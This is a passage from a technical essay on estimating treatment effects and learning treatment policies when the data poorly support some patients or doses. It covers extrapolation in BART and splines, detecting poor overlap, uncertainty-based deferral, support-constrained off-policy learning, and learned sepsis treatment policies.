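In their 2022 paper on extrapolation for BART, Wang and colleagues instead attach a Gaussian process to the final groups of each tree. They use this process when a new case lies outside the range of its group's training data. They report that standard BART gives overly narrow intervals at such points, and that their method outperformed it and other common alternatives in simulations.

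Using a Gaussian process with the usual kernels means assuming that a trend fades beyond the data instead of continuing. Suppose the outcome at the edge of the data is known exactly and lies 10 points above the prior mean. With the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is distance and ℓ is the length-scale, the prediction is 6.1 points above the mean at one length-scale from the edge and 1.4 points above it at two. The variance reaches 63 per cent of its maximum at one length-scale and 98 per cent at two, whereas Lipschitz bounds keep widening with distance.

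### Straight tails for patients unlike those in a trial

*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (Zou, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) builds on the approach of Nethery and colleagues. Zou and colleagues wanted to apply the results of a 150-patient trial of depression care after heart attacks and unstable angina to patients in a national database of health records. A patient's support depends on the probability that someone with the same covariates would take part in the trial. Many patients in the database have a very low probability of taking part, and few trial participants resemble them.

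Their SplineBART model predicts the outcome without the treatment using trees. It models the treatment effect as

trees(x) + spline(φ(p̂)),

where p̂ is the estimated probability of taking part and φ is a change of scale. The spline is a natural cubic one, with straight tails. A second version, DSplineBART, also adds a spline to the prediction without treatment.

Zou and colleagues simulated trials of 150 patients and target groups of 500, and repeated each setting 250 times. The table compares ordinary BART, SplineBART, and a version of SplineBART that replaces the spline with more trees. Individual outcomes vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1.

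| Effects and shift from trial to target | BART: bias, coverage | Trees instead of spline: bias, coverage | SplineBART: bias, coverage | SplineBART: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, moderate | 0.92, 44% | 0.84, 58% | −0.08, 96% | 2.7 |
| Linear, strong | 2.33, 0% | 2.11, 5% | −0.29, 95% | 4.9 |
| Nonlinear, moderate | 1.55, 49% | 1.52, 64% | −0.46, 97% | 6.8 |
| Nonlinear, strong | 2.26, 6% | 2.04, 22% | −0.24, 98% | 8.1 |

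The tree-only version uses the same participation score as SplineBART, so most of the improvement comes from the spline. SplineBART's intervals reflect the uncertainty, but in the last row its interval is more than three times as wide as ordinary BART's.

These results concern averages over the target group, which can be accurate even when individual errors are large. In the setting with linear effects and a strong shift, patients with very high or very low values of one covariate rarely join the trial. Two otherwise identical patients with values of 3 and −2 have the same participation score, but their true effects differ by 5 points. The spline adds the same amount to both. Such errors can cancel in an average, but a policy that decides for each patient would make mistakes in both directions.

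A "straight" tail also depends on the scale. Suppose the trial covers participation probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6, the estimated effect changes by 2 points over that range in a straight line, and the model extends the line down to a probability of 0.001. The further change in the effect is:

- 1.0 point on the original probability scale
- 6.2 points on the log-odds scale, log[p/(1 − p)]
- 2.5 points on the inverse Gumbel scale, −log(−log p)

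Zou and colleagues chose the inverse Gumbel scale. In their simulations, the original scale gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and the log-odds scale gave very wide intervals. These results support the choice for populations like the simulated ones, but we can't tell from a real trial's records which scale makes the tail straight.

In the depression trial, the programme reduced symptoms by 2.2 points more than usual care did, on a scale from 0 to 63. For patients in the database whose depression began two to six months after their heart problem, BART estimated a benefit of about 2.7 points and SplineBART 4.9, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.5. The straight tail accounts for only part of this difference, because models that also had a separate component for the effect, but no spline, estimated at least 4.3 points. Nobody has run the trial in the wider population, so it's unknown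 which estimate is closest.

### Why splines can be both the fault and the remedy

In the dosage experiments of Schweisthal and colleagues, spline heads without a support limit led to some of the worst policies. SplineBART's splines differ from those heads in several ways, including having fewer coefficients. With 73 treated patients, the rule of Zou and colleagues allows four knots, which gives the effect's spline three coefficients. With two doses, DCNet needs 25 coefficients for every weight in its head.

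SplineBART and DCNet also extrapolate in different directions. SplineBART's spline follows a single score that summarises how unlike the trial participants a patient is, and it is linear in its tail. DCNet's splines follow the doses themselves, so they extrapolate into several corners of the dose space at once, and their errors can grow with the square of each dose. DCNet also gives a single prediction with no interval, whereas Nethery and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both report more uncertainty further from the data.

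The most important difference may be that an average effect includes every patient's prediction, whether too high or too low, while a plug-in policy picks the option with the highest prediction. Straight tails don't stop it from picking one whose prediction is too high. With the natural cubic spline fitted to the three low-dose readings, a plug-in policy would choose dose 1, where the true outcome is 0, and so would a policy that ranked doses by the lower end of the spline's textbook interval. A policy based on an extrapolated trend therefore needs intervals that allow for the trend itself being wrong. Neither Nethery and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested their intervals for use in a policy.

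## Can poor support be detected?

A support limit protects patients only if it correctly identifies which doses are poorly supported for them. In the invented hospital, a four-cell table is enough to show the gap. With dozens of covariates and several continuous doses, hardly any two records match, so a statistical model has to estimate which combinations are well supported, and that model can be wrong too. Analysts look for gaps in the data using estimated propensities or densities, explicit descriptions of the supported region, and the outcome model's own uncertainty.

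### Density thresholds and units

A minimum propensity of 0.05 means the same for every drug because a probability has no units, but a density is a probability per unit of dose, so the effect of a minimum density depends on the unit. Suppose doctors give one kind of patient doses that are normally distributed with a mean of 50 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg. The density at 50 mg is then 0.04. If the hospital recorded the same doses in tenths of a milligram, the mean would be 500, the standard deviation 100, and the density at the mean 0.004. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore permit the most common dose if doses were recorded in milligrams, but forbid every dose if they were recorded in tenths of a milligram. With two drugs, both recorded in the smaller unit, the joint density falls a hundredfold.

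The dosage study by Schweisthal and colleagues avoids this problem by setting the threshold at the 5 per cent quantile of the recorded combinations' densities. A change of unit divides the threshold and every density by the same number, so the same doses stay above the threshold. But different doses may pass if the scale is stretched unevenly. For example, replacing each dose t with its natural logarithm multiplies the density by t. If the density is 0.02 at 10 mg and 0.005 at 100 mg, it becomes 0.2 and 0.5 on the log scale, so the larger dose now appears better supported.

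The 5 per cent threshold is also arbitrary, because it rules out one in twenty recorded choices whether the records contain a wide gap or none at all. A density or a propensity does not reflect how many similar patients the records contain. A propensity of 0.05 could correspond to 50 records among 1,000 similar patients or to one among 20.

### Unfamiliar patients pass a limit on doses

For any patient, the estimated density has to add up to 1 over all doses, so some doses will look well supported however unusual the patient is. Suppose a hospital's patients are all between 20 and 80 years old, and doctors give them a mean dose of 0.1 plus 0.01 per year of age, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the density model is linear in age, it predicts a mean dose of 0.16 for a six-year-old, with a density there of 8.0, as high as the peak for any adult. A support limit would permit this dose, although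 the hospital has never treated a child.

A limit on actions therefore needs a separate check on the covariates. *Exposing Disparities in Flood Adaptation for Equitable Future Interventions* (Cano Pecharroman and Hahn, 2023), a study of American flood insurance, includes one. It models claims with normalising flows, the type of density model used in the dosage study, and estimates the effect of a flood programme only for communities whose characteristics lie within the support of the data.

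### Rules that describe the supported region

Oberst and colleagues require both covariate support and a minimum propensity. They illustrate why with a point where both treatments have moderate propensities but which lies away from all the data. Their algorithm, OverRule, describes the region of overlap in rules that a doctor can read. It works in three steps:

1. Scatter artificial points evenly over all possible covariate values, and look for simple rules that contain as few of these points as possible but still contain a chosen share of the real patients, such as 98 per cent.
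2. Fit a propensity model to the patients who satisfy these rules, and mark those for whom every action has a propensity of at least 0.1.
3. Look for further rules that separate the marked patients from the rest.

For example, OverRule found the rule "not both male and a maternity patient" in a data set of surgical patients. Sex and maternity surgery are each recorded as one of two values, giving four combinations, so the rule removes a quarter of the artificial points. It removes no patients.

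Oberst and colleagues tested the algorithm on job-training data for which they had a good idea which people it should include. Some people had been in a randomised trial, which guarantees overlap, while the others were outsiders who mostly didn't resemble the participants. The table shows the share of outsiders that each method wrongly included and the share of trial participants that it wrongly excluded.

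| Method | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each covariate | 12% | 38% |
| Logistic propensity model | 10% | 9% |
| OverRule, using that model | 15% | 9% |
| MaxBox, using that model | 4% | 35% |

MaxBox, an earlier method, looks for the largest box of covariate values that contains only people with acceptable propensities. OverRule's readable rules were slightly less accurate than the propensity model they summarise. The paper gives that model a balanced accuracy of 96 per cent, but its error rates imply about 90. Wrong inclusions are the more dangerous error, because a policy will then rely on unsupported predictions. However, some of the outsiders may have resembled the trial participants, so the true rate of wrong inclusions could be lower.

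Oberst and colleagues also examined whether hospital records could be used to evaluate a guideline on antibiotics for urinary tract infections. The data covered about 65,000 patients and four drugs. Because they were evaluating a single policy, the algorithm only had to find patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of receiving the drug that the guideline recommends. This group contained 42,000 patients, or 64 per cent. One of the rules defining the group covered women treated as outpatients, and another covered less complicated cases among younger women in hospital. An infectious-disease specialist found that the rules made clinical sense.

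As a further check, the researchers selected 14,000 patients who clearly met the guideline's criteria. The region included 96 per cent of them, so it rarely excluded the most obvious cases. But this check can't show whether the other 28,000 or so patients in the region belonged there.

### Searching for a planted gap

Oberst and colleagues also tested whether OverRule could find a gap they had created. They took a sample of 5,000 patients from the antibiotic records, removed all men with an irregular heartbeat (about 5 per cent of patients), and checked whether the final rules excluded such men. OverRule found the gap in 50 per cent of runs when the rules had to contain 95 per cent of patients, in 88 per cent when they had to contain 97 per cent, and in 62 per cent when they had to contain 98 or 99 per cent.

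One reason the algorithm can miss a gap is that rare features use up the allowance for excluded patients. If 1 per cent of patients have a certain feature, a rule against it excludes only those patients but removes half of the artificial points. Five such rules exclude about 5 per cent of patients and leave only 1/32, or 3 per cent, of the points. If the real gap covers a quarter of the remaining space, a rule for it removes less than 1 per cent of the original points. With a complexity penalty of 1 per cent per condition, a two-condition rule for the gap has a penalty of 2 per cent, which is more than the share of points it removes, so the algorithm leaves it out.

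The algorithm also found many gaps that nobody had planted. Some had an obvious explanation, such as the absence of pregnant veterans when most veterans in the data were men. Most were pairs of rare features, such as two uncommon drugs, that were probably missing from the data by chance. The rules don't distinguish these chance gaps from structural ones, so someone with medical knowledge has to review them.

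### Deferring when the model is uncertain

Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, use the outcome model's own uncertainty to detect poor support. They treat a missing action as a form of covariate shift, in which a model has to make predictions for inputs unlike those in its training data. If no patient over 80 received the high dose, the model of high-dose outcomes has no training data for that age group. Likewise, if the hospital has never treated a child, neither dose's model has any data on children. One measure of uncertainty can therefore detect both unfamiliar patients and untried actions.

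Jesson and colleagues measure this uncertainty with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a neural network. They make each prediction 100 times with different units switched off and calculate how much the predicted treatment effect varies. For example, suppose three versions of a network predict that the high dose will add 9, 10 and 11 points for a patient aged 60, and −8, 10 and 28 points for a patient aged 85. The average is 10 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.8 for the younger patient and 14.7 for the older one. This measure leaves out ordinary variation in patients' outcomes. If the measure exceeds a threshold, the system makes no recommendation and defers to a human expert.

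An experiment by Jesson and colleagues shows how a propensity rule can defer the wrong cases. They used images of handwritten digits as patients. The training data contained 6,000 nines, one in nine of them treated; about 670 twos, all treated; and about 670 of each other digit, half of them treated. A rule that defers extreme propensities correctly defers the twos first. It then defers the nines, whose propensity is 0.11, and keeps the other digits, whose propensity is 0.5. Yet the nines have twice as many treated examples as any of these other digits, and 16 times as many untreated ones. The true effect was 1 or −1 for every image. With half of the cases deferred, one network's typical error in predicting the effect for the rest was 0.295 with random deferral, 0.227 with the propensity rule and 0.037 with the uncertainty rule.

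Jesson and colleagues also used two datasets with real covariates and simulated outcomes, one from a programme of home visits for infants and the other from a study of pregnant women and their children. They made a harder version of the infant data by removing all children of unmarried mothers, about half of the total, from the training set but not the test set. The table shows the typical error in the predicted treatment effects, among cases that were not deferred, for a pair of neural networks (one for each treatment) and for the tree model BART.

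| Test data and share deferred | Model | Random | Propensity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, 10% | Networks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Infants, 10% | BART | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Infants, group missing from training, 50% | Networks | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Infants, group missing from training, 50% | BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Pregnancy study, 10% | Networks | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Pregnancy study, 10% | BART | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

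The uncertainty rule had the lowest error with all six models that Jesson and colleagues tested. The propensity rule did little better than random deferral, even in the harder version of the infant data. This is expected, since a propensity score does not measure how familiar a patient is. The size of the uncertainty rule's advantage in that version is less certain, because they chose each threshold to defer a given share of the training cases. If the unfamiliar children had more uncertain predictions, the rule may have deferred more than half of the test cases, leaving only the easiest. The experiments also assign no penalty to deferral.

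### When confidence grows with distance

A network's own confidence can be misleading far from its data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks that sort inputs into classes. Such a network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The scores of a ReLU network eventually follow straight lines in any direction, so the gap between the highest score and the others normally keeps growing. As a result, the probability of one class tends to 1. If the gap between two classes is half the distance s from the origin, the probability of the leading class is

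1 / (1 + e^(−s/2)),

which is 0.73 at s = 2 and 0.99995 at s = 20. Hein and colleagues point out that letting the classifier refuse uncertain cases doesn't help, because it isn't uncertain about these.

If the propensity model is a ReLU network, it may give one action a propensity close to 1 for a patient far from the data. A support limit would then permit that action, whereas trimming would exclude the patient because the propensity is extreme.

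The proof concerns the confidence of a single network, whereas Jesson and colleagues measure disagreement between versions of a network. Disagreement can be a better signal, depending on the type of outcome. Suppose two versions predict outcomes of 0.5s and s at distance s from the training data. Their predictions differ by 1 at s = 2 and by 10 at s = 20, so the disagreement grows with distance, as it should. If the same numbers are instead scores that are converted to probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88 at s = 2. At s = 20, both are almost exactly 1, so the disagreement nearly disappears far from the data.

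Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which is built from bell-shaped functions around the training points, by contrast returns to equal probabilities far from the data, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean. With two classes, the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance to a training point, and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any point more than 2.5 units from all the data.

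The theorem for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise pictures to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with similar accuracy on the original task. Jesson and colleagues try a related idea with one of their models. They switch the treatment in each record and train the model to be uncertain about the result. This raised uncertainty where overlap failed but didn't improve deferral on the digit images. When half of the cases were deferred, the error was 0.037 with this training and 0.033 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

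### More recent evidence on model uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) lists failure detection among the main uses of uncertainty in estimating treatment effects. But it is hard to find studies from 2025 and 2026 that directly test whether ensembles or Bayesian networks can detect poor overlap. Related studies show that a model's uncertainty also depends on its design and training.

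*Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival* (2026) compares two ways of setting up a deep network on the same trial data. The 95% intervals for the treatment's effect averaged 1.06 wide when one network covered both treatments and 5.09 when each treatment had its own network. A fixed limit on uncertainty could therefore defer almost everyone with separate networks and almost no one with a single network. Deferring a fixed share of cases, as Jesson and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the two set-ups may still rank patients differently. The intervals from the paper's own method, a Bayesian forest, contained the true value 96% of the time in simulations, though the simulations didn't specifically test poor overlap.

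Low variation between training runs also does not always mean that a case is well supported. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) gradually reduced overlap in simulations and measured how much the estimated effects varied over five runs. One learner used overlap weights, which give less influence to people who almost always receive the same treatment. Its estimates varied little even when overlap was very low. This stability is useful for estimation, but a system that deferred only when runs disagreed might miss the cases with the least data.

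Poor support is even harder to detect in sequences of decisions. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) notes that overlap shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer. If each of ten daily doses has a propensity of 0.5, the whole sequence has a propensity of 1 in 1,024, although no single day's choice looks unusual.

### Many covariates

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes a tension between two assumptions behind all these methods. Recording more covariates usually makes it more plausible that there is no unmeasured confounding, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible.

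D'Amour and colleagues show how restrictive strong overlap becomes. Suppose half of the patients receive a treatment, and every propensity lies between η and 1 − η. If there are p uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the treated and untreated groups' means can be at most

√( 1/[η(1 − η)] − 4 ) / √p.

With η = 0.1, this limit is 0.84 standard deviations for 10 covariates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.04 for 4,000, the number of gene measurements in the dosage study's cancer data. With thousands of uncorrelated covariates, the doctors' choices would have to be almost unrelated to the typical covariate. The limit is looser when covariates are strongly correlated, because they carry much of the same information.

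Small differences between groups add up across covariates. In the next table, the covariates are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups.

| Number of covariates | Best possible accuracy in predicting treatment | Patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
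| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 would remove almost everyone in the last two rows. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that the share of patients left after trimming is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by the trimming threshold.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that if every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict the treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η. An accuracy of 98 per cent therefore means that some patients have a propensity of at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Analysts can use this to show that overlap is poor without trusting any estimated propensity, but low accuracy doesn't show that overlap is good. In the invented hospital, the best classifier is right only 60 per cent of the time, although no patient over 80 received the high dose. D'Amour and colleagues announced a separate paper on such tests, and a talk by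 Lei (2022), *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, appears to present that work.

One response to poor overlap is to reduce the covariates to a summary. If doctors choose a treatment using only a few covariates or an underlying trait such as severity, overlap in those covariates or that trait is enough. The analyst must then assume that the summary also accounts for all confounding. The summary can instead describe how covariates affect the outcome. If recovery depends only on age and blood pressure, it doesn't matter that other covariates predict the treatment. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

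Another response is to leave out covariates that predict the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. Suppose one doctor always prescribes the high dose and another the low dose, and patients see whichever doctor is on duty. If the analyst includes the doctor's name as a covariate, every propensity is 0 or 1, and any detector based on propensities will show no overlap. Without the name, every propensity is 0.5, and the records are as good as a randomised trial. But this works only if the doctors are equally good in other respects. If the one who prescribes the high dose also gives better care, leaving out the name makes the high dose look more effective than it is.

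## What exclusion costs

Even if a hospital knew exactly which combinations of patient and dose its records support, a policy limited to them would fall short of the best possible policy whenever some patients needed a dose that doctors had never tried. In the example of three readings, the records end at a dose of 0.4 and the best dose is 2/3, so the limit lowers the outcome by 0.352 on a scale where the best outcome is 1.

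Sachdeva and colleagues studied this cost in systems such as recommenders and voice assistants.

### Regret that more data can't remove

The support divergence of a policy is the average probability that it takes an action the logging policy never takes in such a case:

D(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) ], summing over the actions a that have zero propensity for X.

In the original hospital, giving everyone the high dose has a support divergence of 0.2, because a fifth of patients are over 80 and none of them received that dose. Keeping these patients on the low dose reduces the divergence to 0.

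Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a learner picks the policy with the highest inverse-propensity estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, if the logging policy is among the candidates, there are rewards for which the learner can end up with a regret of at least

(r_max − r_min) · max D(π),

even with unlimited data. The maximum is over all candidate policies. With a divergence of 0.2 and scores from 0 to 100, this is 20 points.

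In the proof, every supported action earns the lowest reward and every unsupported action the highest. Weighting counts the missing rewards as 0, so nothing in the estimates favors the unsupported actions, and the learner gets none of their benefit.

When rewards run from −1 to 0, the learner takes unsupported actions too readily instead of too cautiously, because weighting counts them as 0, the best possible reward. In the paper's example, a policy worth −0.7 that takes unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time can tie with one worth −0.1. If those actions earn −1 and the policy's other actions average −0.25, its true value is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.7, but weighting counts only the supported part, 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1.

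### Forbidding, imputing and capping

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The simplest forbids unsupported actions by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the others. This removes the bias, but it rules out the best action when that action is unsupported, even if many similar cases received it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out the logging policy's propensities for every new case. After several rounds of retraining, that means running the whole chain of earlier policies.

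Another remedy is to impute a reward for each unsupported action, either the lowest possible reward or a regression model's prediction. The bias is then the average error of the imputed rewards on the unsupported actions that the policy takes, and nothing in the records limits how large that error can be.

The third remedy allows some unsupported actions but caps their total weight, so that D(π) can't exceed a chosen κ. Analysts can estimate D(π) from the recorded propensities alone, because on average

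(1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) = 1 − D(π).

In the hospital, "high dose for everyone" matches 400 records, each with a propensity of 0.5 and so a weight of 2. The average weight over 1,000 patients is 0.8, so the divergence is 0.2. The paper's guarantee for this estimate is loose. It requires about 7.4 million records for 95 per cent confidence when the smallest propensity is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.05.

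To apply the cap, Sachdeva and colleagues add a constant k to every recorded reward before weighting, which is equivalent to imputing a reward of −k for every unsupported action. Capping is therefore also a form of imputation, and it requires choosing one value for all unsupported actions. If the application doesn't determine a risk tolerance, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest choosing k on validation data, using an estimate that assigns unsupported actions the average reward of rarely chosen ones. This assumes that actions the system never took are about as good as those it seldom took.

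A cap on total weight suits a website better than a hospital. With κ = 0.05, the hospital could give the untried dose to a quarter of its patients over 80. The risk would be small when averaged across all patients, but only those given the dose would face it.

### Experiments with images and card payments

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each action was a guess at the class, with a reward of 1 if correct. The logging policy was a network they had trained for only two passes through the data, and it was 57 per cent accurate. To create gaps, they made this policy favour its preferred labels more strongly and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. They also used records of credit-card payments, treating 20 features of each payment as covariates and another eight as the rewards of eight possible actions.

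Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly on both data sets. Sachdeva and colleagues conjecture that it often removed the best action. Forbidding also gained least from more training data, as one would expect if the remaining actions limit what a policy can achieve. Imputing the lowest reward tended to do better than forbidding, and imputing a regression model's predictions tended to do better still. The cap and the doubly robust estimator did well on both data sets.

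With the cap, accuracy on the images fell only from 88.4 to 84.7 per cent as the share of unsupported labels rose from 43 to 81 per cent. On the card data, the average reward was 0.793 without gaps and 0.759 with 80 per cent of actions unsupported, compared with 0.71 for the original logging policy.

When 81 per cent of labels lack support, about two of the ten remain for each image. A policy limited to those two fails whenever neither is correct. The capped policy could also choose unsupported labels. The network's predictions for these were often right in this task, probably because it had learned from other photographs what, say, a frog looks like.

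Regression imputation, the doubly robust estimator and the plug-in policy all performed substantially worse as the researchers trained the regression model on fewer input features. The cap doesn't use that model, so its results stayed the same. Shifting the rewards from a 0–1 scale to a scale from −1 to 0 made plain weighting perform much worse, but the cap still performed well.

### Why exclusion worked for doses and failed for images

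In the dosage simulations of Schweisthal and colleagues, the best dose combination was always the doctors' most likely choice, so the support limit excluded nothing of value and kept policies away from the spline heads' errors at high doses. In the image experiment, the logging policy was often wrong, so the gaps contained many correct answers, and the networks could predict fairly well there.

Exclusion is worthwhile when past decisions were already mostly close to the best action and the model extrapolates badly. Sachdeva and colleagues expect designers of real systems to give zero probability mainly to low-reward actions. Where that is true, forbidding those actions should reduce reward much less than it did in their experiments.

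The dose example shows how much the result depends on which doses were recorded. The true outcome is still f(t) = 6.75 t²(1 − t), which peaks at t = 2/3. In each row of the table, researchers fit a quadratic to three noise-free readings. They then choose the dose with the highest predicted outcome under two rules, one limited to the measured range and the other allowing any dose between 0 and 1.

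| Doses measured | Limited rule: dose | Limited rule: regret | Unlimited rule: dose | Unlimited rule: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.028 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.8 | 0.136 | 0.71 | 0.014 |

If the doctors' doses stop at 0.6, just short of the peak, the limit loses almost no benefit and prevents a disaster. If their doses surround the peak, the limit makes no difference. If doctors have always given too much, as in the last row, the limit loses about nine times as much benefit as following the quadratic.

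The hospital can't calculate its own regret, but it can see whether the limit affects the choice of dose. In every row where the limit causes a substantial loss, the limited rule picks a dose at the edge of the measured range. Counting the patients whose doses are at the edge would therefore give a rough warning, though it wouldn't reveal a second, higher peak beyond that range.

### Moving patients to the nearest supported dose

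Bao and Schomaker, in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, propose a gentler rule for studies of what would happen if everyone received a given dose. Each person is assigned the target dose if it is well supported for them, and otherwise the nearest dose that is. Researchers report the average outcome under this rule and the non-overlap ratio, which is the share of people whose target dose the rule changes.

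For each kind of patient, the supported doses form the smallest region that contains, say, 95 per cent of the doses such patients receive. If those doses are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the region runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and a target dose of 0.80 is lowered to 0.70. Because each kind of patient has a separate density threshold, every patient has some permitted doses, whereas a single threshold could leave some patients with none.

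The resulting curve can be misread. Suppose doctors give half of their patients doses from 0 to 0.4 and the other half doses from 0.4 to 0.8, and everyone responds according to f. With a target of 0.7, half of the patients receive 0.7 and the others receive 0.4, so the average outcome is (0.992 + 0.648)/2 = 0.82. If everyone received 0.7, it would be 0.992. A reader who saw only the 0.82 could conclude that 0.7 is a mediocre dose, but the non-overlap ratio of 50 per cent shows that half of the patients did not receive it.

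Bao and Schomaker tested the method in simulations with 1,000 people, repeating each one 1,000 times. Their feasible curve had smaller errors than the standard dose-response curve, especially at extreme doses when the outcome model had the wrong form. The trimmed curve, which drops people for whom the target lacks support, was unstable in places. But Bao and Schomaker measured each curve's error against its own true value. The feasible curve is easier to estimate because it avoids the difficult doses, so a smaller error doesn't mean it is closer to the effect of giving everyone the target.

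Bao and Schomaker then applied the method to a trial of HIV treatment in Zambia and Uganda. Of the 125 children who took the drug efavirenz, 83 had complete data at 36 weeks. They asked how the risk of viral failure (more than 100 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood) depends on the drug's concentration in the blood. Children break the drug down at different speeds, so some can't realistically reach a very low or very high concentration.

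Between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L, the non-overlap ratio was close to zero, and the feasible and standard curves were similar. Outside that range, the ratio rose and the curves separated, and the records can't show which curve is closer to the truth. Doctors also control the concentration only through the dose, so they can't directly prescribe even a "feasible" concentration.

Like a support limit, the method also needs a separate check for unfamiliar patients.

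### Learned treatments for sepsis

Sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, has become a common test case for learned treatment policies. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about how much to give.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports that learned policies, when nothing restricted them, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so the recorded actions look bad. The data contain no very sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm may rate that untried option as better.

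The same paper shows how a narrow choice of actions can distort a policy. When the algorithm had few treatments to choose from, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed extra care, and intubation was the only extra care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options. They had limited the options to simplify the problem, but excluding treatments with too little data could have the same effect if it removed most of them.

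The AI Clinician, a well-known policy for treating sepsis, could recommend only actions that clinicians had taken relatively often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that in 513 of the system's 750 patient states, more than 5 per cent of clinicians had taken the recommended action. That leaves 237 states, almost a third, in which at most 5 per cent had done so. Five per cent is a modest standard, because the system chooses among 25 combinations of doses and the average combination therefore accounts for 4 per cent of decisions. The count also gives every state equal weight, however many patients it contains.

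The critics found that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answer that weighting leaves only patients who received no drugs for evaluating this policy, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argue that this does not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors gave.

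A restriction can also make a policy appear to agree with clinicians. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the policy can't recommend a vasopressor in any state where no recorded patient received one. It disagreed with clinicians less often about vasopressors than about fluids. The paper attributes this at least partly to the restriction, which leaves fewer opportunities to disagree.

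Conversely, a policy can differ widely from average practice while staying within the range of decisions the data cover. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin to the standard vasopressor. Among 10,217 validation patients, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent, while clinicians started it in 31 per cent. The rule would also have started it when patients were on a lower dose of the standard drug, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for clinicians.

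Nearly a third of the patients received vasopressin, so the data contain many examples of the treatment. The two percentages don't show how many of these patients resemble the additional patients whom the rule would treat. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the rule. This estimate comes from past records, so unrecorded differences between patients could account for some of the reduction. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for such confounding.

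### Who decides for excluded patients

If a policy makes no recommendation for a patient, the hospital can continue its usual practice. In the invented hospital's records, patients over 80 have an average score of 50 under that practice. But a common decision isn't necessarily a safe one. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazardous situations in sepsis care and counted them in intensive-care records. One was giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Clinicians did this at 54 per cent of the recorded points where blood pressure was low, so a support limit would permit it. Some of these patients may have been well enough to go without treatment.

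Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for all four hazards, whether or not the decisions were common. Clinicians made hazardous decisions at 2.2 per cent of data points, the original system at 2.0 per cent and the retrained one at 1.9 per cent. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but that doesn't measure what patients would lose. The researchers expected a fall because the penalties count against the new score.

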